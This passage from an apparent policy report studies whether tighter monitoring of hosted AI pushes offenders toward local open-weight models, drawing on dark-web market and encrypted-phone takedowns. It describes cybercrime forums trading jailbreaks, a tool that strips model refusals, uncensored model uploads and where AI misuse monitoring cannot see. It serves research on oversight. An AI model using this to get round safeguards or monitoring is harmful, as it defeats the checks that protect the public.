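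A trade can also recover without anybody moving. In December 2014 Dutch police arrested a man who sold MDMA as "HollandOnline" on Agora, a dark-web market. Ladegaard (2019), in *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, compared the weekly revenue of 18 other Dutch sellers before and after the arrest, leaving out the Christmas period. Their combined revenue rose by 21%, replacing about 59% of what HollandOnline had earned. Police kept the arrest secret until March, so fear of arrest is unlikely to explain the part of the trade that disappeared.

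### From one phone network to the next

Outside researchers cannot easily follow users from one phone network to another, because users' pseudonyms were visible only inside closed systems. Most of the evidence comes from police who could read users' messages.

When Phantom Secure closed in March 2018, its customers could switch to several rivals, including EncroChat, Sky ECC and Ciphr. Cheviron does not say how many went to each. The sellers moved too, as ANOM's first distributors did. Buyers trusted them personally, so they could probably bring customers along.

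ANOM had several hundred users in October 2019, most of them in Australia. Demand rose after police announced the EncroChat operation in July 2020, and rose much more after Sky ECC closed. On 12 March 2021 a US grand jury charged the chief executive of Sky Global, which ran Sky ECC, and the network shut down. ANOM grew from about 3,000 active users before then to close to 9,000 by mid-May, an increase Cheviron attributes directly to the charges.

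The same FBI office in San Diego was running ANOM, and the charges came from a grand jury in its own district. The charges led some users of the closed network, whose messages police could already read, to buy ANOM phones. Cheviron's affidavit does not describe the charges as a way of recruiting ANOM customers.

Even so, ANOM attracted only a small part of Sky ECC's users. Sky had about 70,000 active users in 2020, so even if all 6,000 of ANOM's new users came from Sky, they made up less than 9% of that total. The others may have chosen different brands, gone back to ordinary apps or stopped using special phones. ANOM might have gained more if the FBI had kept it running after June 2021, but The Record's *FBI and Australian police ran an encrypted chat platform* (2021) reports that some groups seem to have noticed that March that the app was sending their conversations to outside servers.

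Some users already owned phones from several brands. Cheviron describes traffickers who arranged drug shipments on ANOM but used Ciphr or Sky to discuss hiding the money. When one network closed, they may only have had to do more on a phone they already owned.

The market fragmented after ANOM closed. Ghost and Matrix took some of the demand until police shut both down in 2024. When Europol announced Ghost's closure, it said criminals were turning to less established or custom-built tools, and to popular messaging apps. Police could not treat every user of the popular apps as a suspect, because a trafficker is one among many millions.

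### What dark-web markets show about moving

Researchers can measure displacement better on dark-web markets, websites where people use anonymity software such as Tor to sell drugs and other illegal goods. Sellers keep the same user name so that buyers can find their reviews. Because the reviews are public, researchers can estimate sales and recognise sellers who reappear elsewhere.

Ladegaard studied Silk Road 2, which police closed in November 2014, by downloading pages from three markets every day and matching sellers' names. Of 672 sellers active on Silk Road 2 in its last weeks, 357 (53%) traded on Agora afterwards and 298 (44%) on a market called Evolution. Some probably used both, so the two figures can't be added, but at least 53% carried on trading. The former Silk Road 2 sellers made about $2.9 million a month on Agora and $2.7 million on Evolution, compared with about $6.6 million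 a month for all of Silk Road 2 before it closed.

An earlier study by Décary-Hétu and Giommoni estimated that only 8% of sellers on the closed markets had registered on new ones after 12 weeks. Ladegaard points out that the study covered more markets but relied on data that others had collected irregularly. The two studies may also have counted displacement differently, because a seller who already had an account on Agora could continue trading there without registering anywhere, and would then count as displaced only in Ladegaard's figures.

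How quickly the trade recovered depends on the measure. After the 2014 operation, the number of available markets fell from 19 to 12 and took about six months to recover. After police closed two large markets, AlphaBay and Hansa, in July 2017, the number fell from 26 to 17 and was still 17 eleven months later. The University of Sydney's *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* (2017), which estimated trade from buyers' reviews, found that total sales returned to their previous level less than a month after the 2017 closures. Buyers and sellers had moved into fewer markets.

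Waldner and Moeller studied how sellers chose a new market after Flugsvamp 3.0, a Swedish drug market, closed on 30 October 2021. Its own administrators shut it down, citing unspecified security reasons. A successor called Flugsvamp 4.0 opened three days later, but there were rumours of fraud about it, and most sellers went to Archetyp, a market run from Germany. Among 83 Swedish sellers on Archetyp, those who sold more tended to have arrived earlier, and the correlation was moderately strong. Posts on discussion forums suggested that others then followed them.

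A busy seller loses more money by waiting than a small one does. The study's sales data come from Archetyp, so it cannot show what share of Flugsvamp's sellers gave up. It also offers little evidence about fear of the police, since no raid had closed Flugsvamp. Archetyp itself lasted until June 2025, when police in six countries helped close it, according to TRM Labs' *Europol Leads International Takedown of Longest Running Darknet Market Archetyp* (2025). *An archetypal drug market*, from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes recovery after such closures as routine.

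#### A market run by police

In 2017 police used displacement more deliberately than they did with ANOM. Dutch police had already secretly taken over Hansa when the FBI closed the much larger AlphaBay in early July without announcing it. Both agencies expected AlphaBay's users to move to Hansa, and trade there more than doubled the following week. The Dutch had turned off encryption for Hansa's private messages, so they could read details such as street addresses. After 27 days in control, they shut Hansa down and announced the operation.

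van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, then examined all 220 sellers who registered on the forum of a surviving market, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. They searched for each seller's user name and PGP key, the encryption key that helps buyers confirm a seller's identity. Half of the sellers had come from AlphaBay, 8% had used both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2% had come from Hansa alone. (The paper's text puts AlphaBay's share at 40%, but its chart and its total of 131 traceable sellers imply 50%.) The remaining 40% had no history the researchers could find.

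The number of sellers without a history rose just after Dutch police revealed that they had run Hansa. The researchers think many were established sellers who had abandoned their names, losing their reputations and regular customers. About a third of the 131 traceable sellers had changed their name, their key or both, while the rest had taken no visible precautions.

This suggests that police infiltration does more damage than an ordinary closure, but the evidence has weaknesses. Hansa was a small market before AlphaBay closed, so few of Dream Market's new sellers would have come from it anyway. Some of the new sellers without a history may have been beginners, since Ladegaard has found that press coverage of a closure attracts new buyers and sellers. The study also traces where Dream Market's new sellers came from, but doesn't measure what share of AlphaBay's sellers moved there.

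### Services that came back but lost their customers

Booters are websites that let paying customers knock other people's websites or internet connections offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022 police seized 48 of the largest, and in May 2023 they seized 11, nine of which had reopened after the first round. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effects using visits to the seized sites, several independent records of attacks, and messages on forums and Telegram. Some of the researchers had helped police choose the targets.

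After the first round, 25 of the 48 services returned, half of them within 19 hours. After the second round, all 11 returned, in a median of 42 hours. Most had bought a new web address that resembled the old one. But the sites that returned after the first round got 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, then recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the police action caused only part of that drop.

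Customers had apparently found other services or other ways to attack. The two biggest booters, which claimed more than half of the attacks booters reported, had escaped both rounds. But the disruption lasted for many operators. Of the first 48 services, 23 never returned, and one operator was soon advertising for work as a programmer.

Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters to catch people looking for a replacement, and showed a warning to anyone who registered. The sites received about 7,000 visits over two months. The agency wanted customers to distrust the market, and Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest in forum discussions than five years earlier. But the total number of attacks recovered, so any deterrence was too weak or too narrow to reduce them for long.

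### Do offenders leave hosted AI for local models?

AI companies could drive users away in a similar way by refusing more requests, closing more accounts and reporting more users. The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers read more than 3,200 of them closely, and the team later added material up to July 2026.

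In 2023 and 2024, forum users swapped jailbreaks, ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Discussion then turned to established jailbreaks for open models that run offline. Nobody updates a copy on a private computer, so a jailbreak that works on it keeps working.

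But users found these offline models slower and much less capable, and said the models needed a lot of computing power. The threads contain little evidence of successful use. In 2025 one user described a sexual-chat scam in which people gave a local model a fake profile, with pictures and videos, and let it handle the messages, but a complicated question was enough to expose it.

Most of the criminal use that Hughes and colleagues found still involved mainstream products. From January 2026, forum users adopted Claude for programming on a large scale, much as ordinary software developers did. They mainly wanted generic code, which a hosted model will often write without a jailbreak. Those who ran into limits or bans could buy someone else's account, look for help evading a ban, or try a less restrictive service, all without running a local model. Many of them thought the Chinese developer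 DeepSeek's models had lighter safeguards than American ones.

Threat reports from AI companies are consistent with this, though they cover only people who kept using hosted models. The middlemen and the Xanthorox service that Google described both gave offenders another way to use hosted models, rather than a model to run on their own machines.

Synthetic child sexual abuse images remain the clear exception. Hughes and colleagues cite Anglia Ruskin University research that found abuse communities retrain open models, partly to get around restrictions.

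The forum evidence counts conversations rather than people, and it covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses private groups and state-backed hackers. A skilled group that had moved to a local model would have little reason to tell strangers about it.

It also mostly concerns refusals, which may push people away more strongly than monitoring does. A user knows at once when a model refuses a request, but may not know that the company is reading the conversation until the company closes the account or the police arrive. If companies publicise their reports to police, monitoring could push people away too, as the announcement about Hansa seems to have done.

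#### What holds people back

Someone who leaves a hosted service for a local model has to pay for hardware, set up the software and accept weaker answers. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which may not matter to a fraudster who needs plausible emails but could matter a great deal to someone attacking a well-defended company.

Running a good model also does not guarantee good results. Hughes and colleagues used a local copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to sort the forum threads, which kept the data under their control but took four days. About 80% of the threads the model selected were relevant, but it almost always misidentified the kind of discussion they contained. A better prompt or a larger model might have done better, but testing that takes time and skill.

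Nobody has measured what share of offenders would move to local models if monitoring of hosted services became stricter. That share determines whether stricter monitoring would catch more offenders or fewer. Suppose 1,000 offenders use a hosted service and the company running it catches 30% of them, or 300. If stricter monitoring raises the rate to 45% but drives 100 offenders to local models, the company catches 405 of the remaining 900. It would catch fewer than before only if more than a third left.

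That calculation treats all offenders as equally harmful, which is probably its weakest point. On Archetyp, the busiest sellers moved first because they had the most to lose by waiting. With AI, the people with the most to lose from detection and the skills to run their own model might leave first. A company could then catch more people while no longer detecting the most dangerous ones.

### Why a move to a local model is different

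When police closed a phone network, many of its users moved to another company that also had servers, staff and software updates. Police could infiltrate that company too, or might already be running it. Each closure also left many customers looking for a replacement at the same time, and police used ANOM and the darknet market Hansa to take in such customers.

Someone who switches from a hosted model to a local one does not join a new service. A download site may record that the person fetched a model, but popular models are downloaded so often that police can infer almost nothing from one more download. Once the person has the model, police have no operator to approach and no new customer list to obtain. A police-run AI service would attract only people who still wanted a hosted model.

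A fraudster who changes models also loses less than a drug seller who starts again under a new name and gives up reviews and customers. The fraudster has no contacts to bring along and can leave at any time.

A new encrypted phone mostly does what the old one did, but hosted AI models keep improving while a downloaded copy stays the same. People who switch to local models may therefore return to hosted ones, or never leave them completely. Traffickers kept separate phones for shipping drugs and hiding money. A fraudster could similarly plan the crime on a local model and polish the letters to victims on a hosted one, whose provider would see only the letters.

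## Why the same method fails on a model that runs offline

Police could read EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM messages because the phones had to exchange data with machines outside the user's control. A model running offline does not, so most of the methods investigators used against the phone networks have no equivalent. Even if police could monitor local models, a search for offenders would mainly turn up innocent people, because most people who download open-weight models are not criminals, whereas most EncroChat customers probably were.

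### The access points one at a time

Someone who runs a model locally has a file of weights, which does nothing until a program loads it. The program converts the user's request into numbers, does a long series of multiplications with the weights, picks the next word or part of a word, and repeats this until the answer is finished. All of this happens in the computer's own memory, so the program can work without a network connection.

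The EncroChat and Sky ECC operations both started from servers in Roubaix. For a local model, the nearest thing to a server is the website that supplied the weights, and it plays no part after the download. Police who seized it could stop new downloads there and perhaps read its logs, but existing copies would keep working, and their owners could pass them on with a memory stick. Kim (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Problem* that local use by default produces no logs or usage reports for anyone else to examine. Sokhansanj (2025) writes in *Local AI Governance* that nobody can monitor local use from outside without hacking the computer.

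The attack on EncroChat came through the phones' update channel. In an email of 24 January 2020, Luke Shrimpton, an officer at the National Crime Agency (NCA), had guessed that the French would use a known software flaw to reach the phones "via the update server", which the phones contacted automatically at regular intervals. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment in *SF and Ors v NCA* (2023) reproduces the email. A weights file does not request updates, and a new version of the model is a separate file that the user can download or ignore.

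The program that loads the weights is a partial exception. Some of these programs may update themselves, as a web browser does. Anyone who controlled the updates could add code that copied every request and answer in readable form, as the French implant did with the chats. But the user can turn updates off, keep the computer offline, or load the same weights into a different program. EncroChat's updates also went only to its customers, while a popular program for running models has many thousands of ordinary users. Police would have to compromise all of them or find a way to send the altered version only to a suspect.

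EncroChat's operator stayed in touch with its customers. A reseller or the help desk could wipe a customer's phone remotely, according to Eurojust, and wholesalers dealt directly with the platform's technicians and administrators. French investigators found a sales guide in the captured data that recommended payment in cryptocurrency and warned sellers that large deliveries could attract police attention. All these people were potential suspects or informants, and the FBI built ANOM around a seller like these. The developer of an open-weight model has no such continuing role, so it would have nothing to hand over about a particular user even under a court order.

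The subscriber list was almost as useful as the messages. EncroChat's machines listed 66,134 SIM cards, of which 10,192 had connected to phone masts in France, according to the French case file as set out in the BGH's EncroChat ruling (BGH, 2022). Police could therefore count the network's customers and see roughly where they were before reading any messages. Europol later used the mast data to decide which messages to send to Germany. Customers also had to renew their subscriptions, at about €1,500 for six months, which kept the company's records current.

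Police can learn much less from a download counter. Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, and one person can download it once and share it with a hundred others. Many sites let people download a model without giving a name, and users never have to renew their access.

Finally, the phones carried messages between people, whereas someone using a local model is not writing to another person. The only copy of the exchange is on the user's own machine, if the program saved one.

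The closest parallel to a local model on EncroChat was the notes app, where customers wrote for themselves. The French judge who authorised the hack in January 2020 relied partly on 3,477 decrypted text files from that app. Customers discussed drug deals unusually openly in these notes because they thought nobody else could read them. People might be equally frank with a local model. But police obtained the notes because EncroChat had kept backups on its servers. With a local model, nobody else holds a backup unless the user's computer copies its files to an online storage service.

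Agents are the main exception, because a local model that sends emails, registers web addresses or probes a company's network has to contact other computers, whose owners may keep records. Those records show what the agent did and perhaps the internet address it came from, but not what the user asked for. They also look much like the records left by a person doing the same things by hand. Using the model only to draft a letter or plan a burglary creates no such records.

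Model developers can look for indirect signs of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest studying abuse of comparable hosted models, monitoring the altered versions of open-weight models that people publish, and sharing warnings across the industry. This could reveal that a new kind of fraud is spreading, but it would not show police who is committing it.

### When most of the people flagged are innocent

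Even if police could test every user of a model, the test's value would depend heavily on the base rate, the share of users who are doing what the test looks for.

Call the base rate p. Let s be the detection rate, the share of offenders the test flags, and f the false alarm rate, the share of innocent users it flags by mistake. Among N users there are pN offenders, and the test flags spN of them. There are (1 − p)N innocent users, and the test flags f(1 − p)N of those. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is the first number divided by the sum of the two. N cancels out:

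precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The two examples below use the same test, which catches nine offenders in ten (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred (f = 0.01).

| | Illustration A: encrypted phone network | Illustration B: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 60,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Base rate (p) | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Offenders | 54,000 | 300 |
| Offenders flagged | 48,600 | 270 |
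| Innocent users flagged | 60 | 29,997 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99.9% | 0.9% |

The 60,000 users in Illustration A match Eurojust's estimate for EncroChat. The 3 million in Illustration B is the monthly download count for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, not a count of people. The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real rate.

The test is equally good in both columns. It fails in Illustration B because offenders are so rare that the one per cent of other users it wrongly flags far outnumber them. The number of users doesn't affect precision, but it does determine the workload. At eight hours per flag, police would spend about 242,000 hours finding 270 offenders, which is two-fifths of the time Belgian police spent in the first year of the Sky ECC investigations.

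Even if one user in 100 were an offender, a hundred times the rate in Illustration B, only about 48% of the flags would be correct. At Illustration B's rate of 1 in 10,000, half the flags would be correct only if the false alarm rate fell to about one innocent user in 11,000.

A second check can raise the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a second test with the same accuracy, whose mistakes were independent of the first test's, examined the 30,267 flagged users in Illustration B. It would keep 243 of the offenders and about 300 of the innocent users, so 45% of the remaining flags would be correct. Hosted providers do something similar when staff read a conversation that software has flagged. In practice the two checks are unlikely to be independent, because a novelist's questions about poison might mislead both. Staff can't check the use of a local model this way because they have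 no conversation to read.

Police hardly needed a test on EncroChat, because owning the phone was the signal. If they flagged every owner as a suspect, s and f would both equal 1 and precision would equal the base rate. By the official French estimate, nine in ten owners would be offenders. If police flagged every downloader in Illustration B, they would be right once in 10,000 times.

Base rates vary between groups, however, and some groups of model users probably include many offenders. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models that people have altered specifically for malicious tasks. If a closed criminal forum were distributing a model retrained to produce child abuse images, its members might be more like EncroChat's customers than like the general public. The forum would also have a server, an administrator and members who wrote to each other, so police could use the methods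 that worked on the phones. But infiltrating the forum would not show police what members did with the model at home.

### How many EncroChat users were criminals?

The 90% in Illustration A is an official figure. Eurojust's *L'enquête EncroChat en France* (2020), a French summary of the case released when French and Dutch authorities announced the operation, put the share of users in France engaged in crime at more than 90%. It equated that share with everyone who had really used the phones, which implies that the rest had barely switched theirs on. The joint press release issued the same day was more careful, referring to "a very high share of users presumably engaged in criminal activity".

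An earlier count in the French case file found a lower share of phones with confirmed criminal use. According to the BGH, after the first month of hacking police had data from 32,477 phones in 121 countries, of which 380 had been at least partly active in France. They had confirmed criminal use on 242 of the 380, or 63.7%. This figure is a minimum, because the other 138 were partly inactive or still awaiting examination. The French judge who extended the operation nonetheless described the customers as almost exclusively criminal, and a month later another judge wrote that the data had shown the system was used only for crime.

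The count does not fully support those phrases. The 380 phones were about 1% of those hacked, and French users may not have been typical of users in the Netherlands, Spain or the UK, where EncroChat was more popular. The police who decided which phones counted as criminal also wanted the operation to continue.

The French summary invited users who said they had acted in good faith to ask for their data to be removed. The number of requests would have been a poor measure of how many customers were legitimate, because anyone who applied had to identify themselves to the Gendarmerie as an EncroChat user.

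In July 2021 the Regional Court in Berlin ruled that having an EncroChat phone was not grounds for suspicion. It accepted that EncroChat's security attracted criminals, but thought it would also appeal to journalists, political activists and companies worried about industrial espionage. The judges compared the phones to crowbars and bolt cutters, which burglars use but which do not by themselves justify a search. They also pointed out that police had arrested only 1,800 people by April 2021, equal to 2.72% of all users or 5.54% of those monitored.

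A higher Berlin court overturned the decision the following month, holding that using such an expensive encrypted phone did justify an initial suspicion, at least in light of what the French had already found. Lukas Theune, a Berlin defence lawyer who quotes both rulings in an article also titled *EncroChat*, sides with the Regional Court. He argues that if encryption alone were enough, German law would not require specific evidence of a serious crime before police hack a device.

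The arrest figures are weak evidence that the other users were innocent, because investigations take years and a user whom police never identified could easily be a criminal. The Record reports that British police had made 2,864 arrests among more than 9,000 UK users by March 2022, or almost a third. An arrest does not prove guilt, but the true share of criminals was probably well above the Berlin court's percentages.

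Britain also had a disputed estimate. A confidential 2019 NCA assessment concluded that only criminals used EncroChat, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal relied on it. In Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp and Signal messages at risk of surveillance following EncroChat ruling*, defence lawyers asked whether the agency had written the assessment to support its application for a hacking warrant, since it already knew that the French were investigating the servers. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the assessment was wrong.

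Who is right matters little for the comparison with AI. Even at a base rate of 5.54%, 84% of the flags from the test in Illustration A would be correct, and at 2.72%, 72% would be. But who is right matters a great deal to EncroChat's customers, because police copied everyone's messages, not only those of people a test had flagged. At 5.54%, more than 30,000 of the monitored phones would have belonged to people who had done nothing wrong.

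### What a local model costs and what it can do

The strongest open models are difficult to run privately. RUSI estimates that the hardware for a leading open-weight model released in July 2026, eight Nvidia B300 processors or the equivalent, costs £220,000 to £260,000 to buy or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. Buying becomes cheaper after six to nine months, ignoring electricity and repairs. A rental company knows who its customer is, so a group that wants to avoid outside companies has to pay the full price upfront.

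Running a model offline is not quite invisible, because the seller of the hardware has a record of the sale. Far fewer people buy eight data-centre processors than download a model, so a list of buyers would be shorter and easier to check. Most of the buyers would still be companies and universities.

Smaller machines can run smaller models, and several techniques reduce the memory a model needs. The main one is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, much like rounding a number to fewer decimal places. The memory the weights need, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters (another word for weights) times the bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 20 billion parameters needs 40 gigabytes at 16 bits but only 10 at four bits, which a good laptop can hold. At four bits, a model with 120 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop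 but manageable on a desktop computer with a lot of memory, and one with a trillion parameters needs 500.

Sokhansanj describes two other techniques. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its weights for each step, so the rest can stay in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on a graphics processor. In distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's ability. Such techniques blur the boundary between the price levels. DeepSeek-R1 normally runs on several servers, but the company Unsloth compressed it enough to run on high-end consumer hardware.

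| Hardware | Cost | Models it can run | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good laptop | Nothing extra for someone who already owns one | Up to roughly 20 billion parameters, compressed | Short persuasive texts, summaries and routine code, with weaker results on long documents and complex reasoning |
| A desktop with a large memory | Thousands of pounds | Around 120 billion parameters, compressed | Close to the best closed models of mid-2025 on at least one specialist test |
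| Eight data-centre processors | £220,000 to £260,000 | The largest open models | Several months behind the best closed models |

Kim puts the average gap between open and closed models at about three months, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate of six months to a year. The AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking tasks, four to seven months, falls between them. These estimates describe the strongest open models, which need expensive machines that few people have at home. The evidence is weaker for models that can run on a laptop, but the gap for them must be wider.

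OpenAI ran the specialist test in the middle row before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model of the time on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. One test in one subject is weak evidence of the model's general ability, but it does show that by 2025 a model of that size could come very close to the best closed models in a sensitive field.

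Evidence from late 2026 on what laptop models can do is thin, but they can do at least what they could in mid-2025, because downloaded weights don't expire. Sokhansanj judged at that time that local models were good enough for summarising documents, answering questions, routine programming and the basic reasoning that simple agents need, but lagged on complex reasoning, original code and very long texts. Newer small models are very likely better, though how much better is uncertain.

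Some crimes don't require a very capable model. Sokhansanj cites a study in which older local models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-2, wrote election disinformation that was indistinguishable from human writing more than half the time. A fraudster who needs convincing letters can probably get them from a laptop, at no extra cost and with no company watching. A criminal who needs one of the largest models would have to spend about a quarter of a million pounds or use someone else's machine.

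Tse and colleagues make a similar distinction and expect the risk from the most capable open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. They also note that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so less skilled users only have to download it. Those users still need suitable hardware, since an altered model needs as much memory as the original. This barrier weakens as developers make smaller models more capable.

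## Where open-weight use still passes through someone else's computer

Criminals who use open-weight models have to get the weights from somewhere, and those without a powerful computer have to run the model on someone else's. Much open-weight use therefore leaves traces with other people or companies. How much those people or companies can see, and could give police, depends on their role.

| Who is involved | What they can see | What police could ask for | What escapes |
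|---|---|---|---|
| A site that hosts models | Uploads and downloads | Uploaders' account details and any download records the site keeps | Everything people do with the model afterwards |
| An inference provider | Every request and answer | Account and payment records, and conversations if the provider stored them | People using a stolen account or another company's app |
| A company renting out processors | Who pays, and when the machine runs | Account records and a copy of the rented machine | Conversations that nobody saved |
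| The owner of a server left open to the internet | Potentially every request | Any logs on the server | Strangers' requests, if the server keeps no logs |
| A seller of criminal chatbots | Customers and their requests | The seller's server, after a seizure | Customers who hid their identity |

### Sites that host models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing language models, gives each published model a page called a repository. The page shows the uploader's account name, usually a download count, and often the model this one is based on. Anyone can collect this information without a court order.

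For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched the site for words such as "uncensored" and "no-filter", which uploaders use to advertise that they have removed a model's safeguards. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. That count may be too high, because the search also included "roleplay", which can describe a model adapted for harmless storytelling. Sokhansanj gave 20 of the models from the search 50 harmful requests, and on average they complied with 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

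Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of these models, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face does not publish per-user figures, so neither number shows how many people downloaded the models.

Download records might still help police who already have a suspect. Many developers ask for contact details before letting people download a model, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Security Institute. But other people republish the same models from their own accounts, often without requiring a login, so people who want to hide their identity can download them without giving their names.

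Uploaders are easier to study than downloaders because there are fewer of them. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts supplied 85.8% of the downloads. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, found a similar concentration. Between January 2024 and March 2026, at least 1,055 accounts published 3,471 original uncensored models. Other accounts then made 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, and three accounts made 52% of the copies.

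Those three accounts are an obvious place to intervene, but their owners are poor suspects. Publishing an uncensored text model is generally legal, and one owner is a student who converts models of every kind, with uncensored ones a small part of the output. Removing the accounts may not achieve much. The second-largest disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but copies of its 936 compressed models still circulate.

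New uncensored models also appear quickly. Heretic, a free program released in late 2025, removes a model's refusals with a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new models per month before its release and about 338 per month afterwards. NPR reports that Heretic's developer is working to keep the tool available even if hosting sites delete the models people make with it.

### Add-on files for making images of real people

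To generate images of a particular person or in a particular style, offenders often need only add a small file, called a LoRA, to an existing model. Someone can make one from about 20 photographs in 15 minutes on a good home computer.

Researchers often cite a figure of 35,000 files for making non-consensual images. It comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the hosting site Civitai. About 80% were also tagged as LoRAs. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times. They came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975.

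The figure counts models that imitate real people, but it does not show that they were made for sexual use. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". Those tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. In a separate sample of 2,083 models of real people, 96% depicted women, and Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that any of the people had consented.

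The uploader's account matters more here than for text models, because the file itself can be illegal. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute a program intended to produce child sexual abuse images. The Act also covers tools for making intimate images of adults without their consent. A record showing who uploaded such a file is direct evidence of an offence. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the maker intended. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions under these laws, or similar American ones, that show how courts will decide this.

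Hosting sites could also check files before publishing them. Mai and colleagues describe a method that feeds random noise through a model and its add-on, then examines the model's internal responses for signs that the add-on specialises in child abuse images. The test doesn't require generating an illegal image. But it detects a type of content rather than a particular person, so a woman could not use it to find out whether someone had made a model of her.

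#### Can hosting data be trusted?

Mai and colleagues object that uploaders supply much of the information on hosting sites and can easily falsify it, and that the information disappears when files move to private channels. The evidence from Civitai largely supports them.

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. In May, under pressure from payment processors, it announced a ban on models of real people. Its users organised on Discord to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Tensor.Art, another hosting site, also announced restrictions under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

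In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) followed what happened to such files. They collected 23,947 image models that uploaders advertised for uses that major hosting sites prohibit or restrict. About three-quarters were for sexual images, but 38% were for copying copyrighted characters, so the total is not a count of dangerous models. It also counts different versions and copies of a model separately.

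CivArchive, a site that publishes no content rules and links to files stored elsewhere, listed 8,318 models, more than a third of the collection. Of the models it added in April 2025, 79% arrived on the 24th, the day after Civitai changed its rules. As of May 2026, CivArchive still gave access to 997 models that Civitai had removed.

Some uploaders also disguised what they were sharing. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names contained altered spellings of sexual or violent words. Many of the files CivArchive linked to were on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories. Of these, 80% had no description or an empty one, so a search for suspicious words would miss them.

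Searching instead for coded words also turns up models that aren't meant for abuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a search for terms such as "petite", "teen" and "realistic" found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face. The researchers accept that a single term does not show what a model is for.

Even so, the files remained available after Civitai removed them. Only 424 accounts had uploaded the files that CivArchive linked to on Hugging Face, and a court could order a company as large as Hugging Face to identify the account holders as far as its records allow. Similarly, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, found that users shared 98.7% of their sexual image models through a single archive site. Of the models on that site, 63.0% had been deleted from their original host at least once. Offenders also need to find the files, which limits how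 well they can hide them.

Some of the trade has moved out of sight, however. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who said one admired maker shared LoRAs only by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers, "because he is American". Requests and links on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban. The researchers suggest some sharing moved there, though the delay makes the connection uncertain.

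### Inference providers

Every request to an inference provider passes through the provider's servers, so it could detect misuse much as OpenAI does. None of the five providers whose documentation RUSI reviewed (Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI) described a mandatory filter on every request and answer. Where the companies offered filters, customers generally had to switch them on, call them separately or add them to their own software.

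Some providers may do more checking than they publish, and five companies are a small sample. But many companies sell access to the same models, so a criminal who runs into a filter at one can try another.

Providers may also choose not to offer uncensored models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many providers. Other companies offer them openly. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from the maker of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models. According to Venice's own figures, this version refuses only 2.2% of requests. Wang and colleagues found 3,928 of the image models in their collection available through another provider, Runware. They could not measure how often people used these models, because providers do not publish usage figures.

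With a court order, police could obtain a customer's account details and any conversations the provider had kept. If it had kept none, they might get only the times and amounts of use.

Many requests reach a provider through an app run by another company or programmer. If the app sends all its users' requests through one account, the provider sees the requests but not the users' identities. Police would then have to ask the app's operator for the users' names, and the operator might be in another country or might not have collected them.

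### Companies that rent out processors

Someone who rents processors and installs a model on them can use it without any AI company seeing the conversations. The rental company knows who pays, when the machine runs and how much data moves in and out, but it does not ordinarily inspect what the machine is processing. From that information alone, a machine writing fraudulent letters may look much like one summarising hospital records.

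If a court allowed it, police could copy a rented machine that runs a model, as French police copied the machines EncroChat rented from OVH. The copy would contain the weights, the settings and any saved conversations. The technique Dutch police used to copy the working memory of a Sky ECC server might also capture a conversation in progress.

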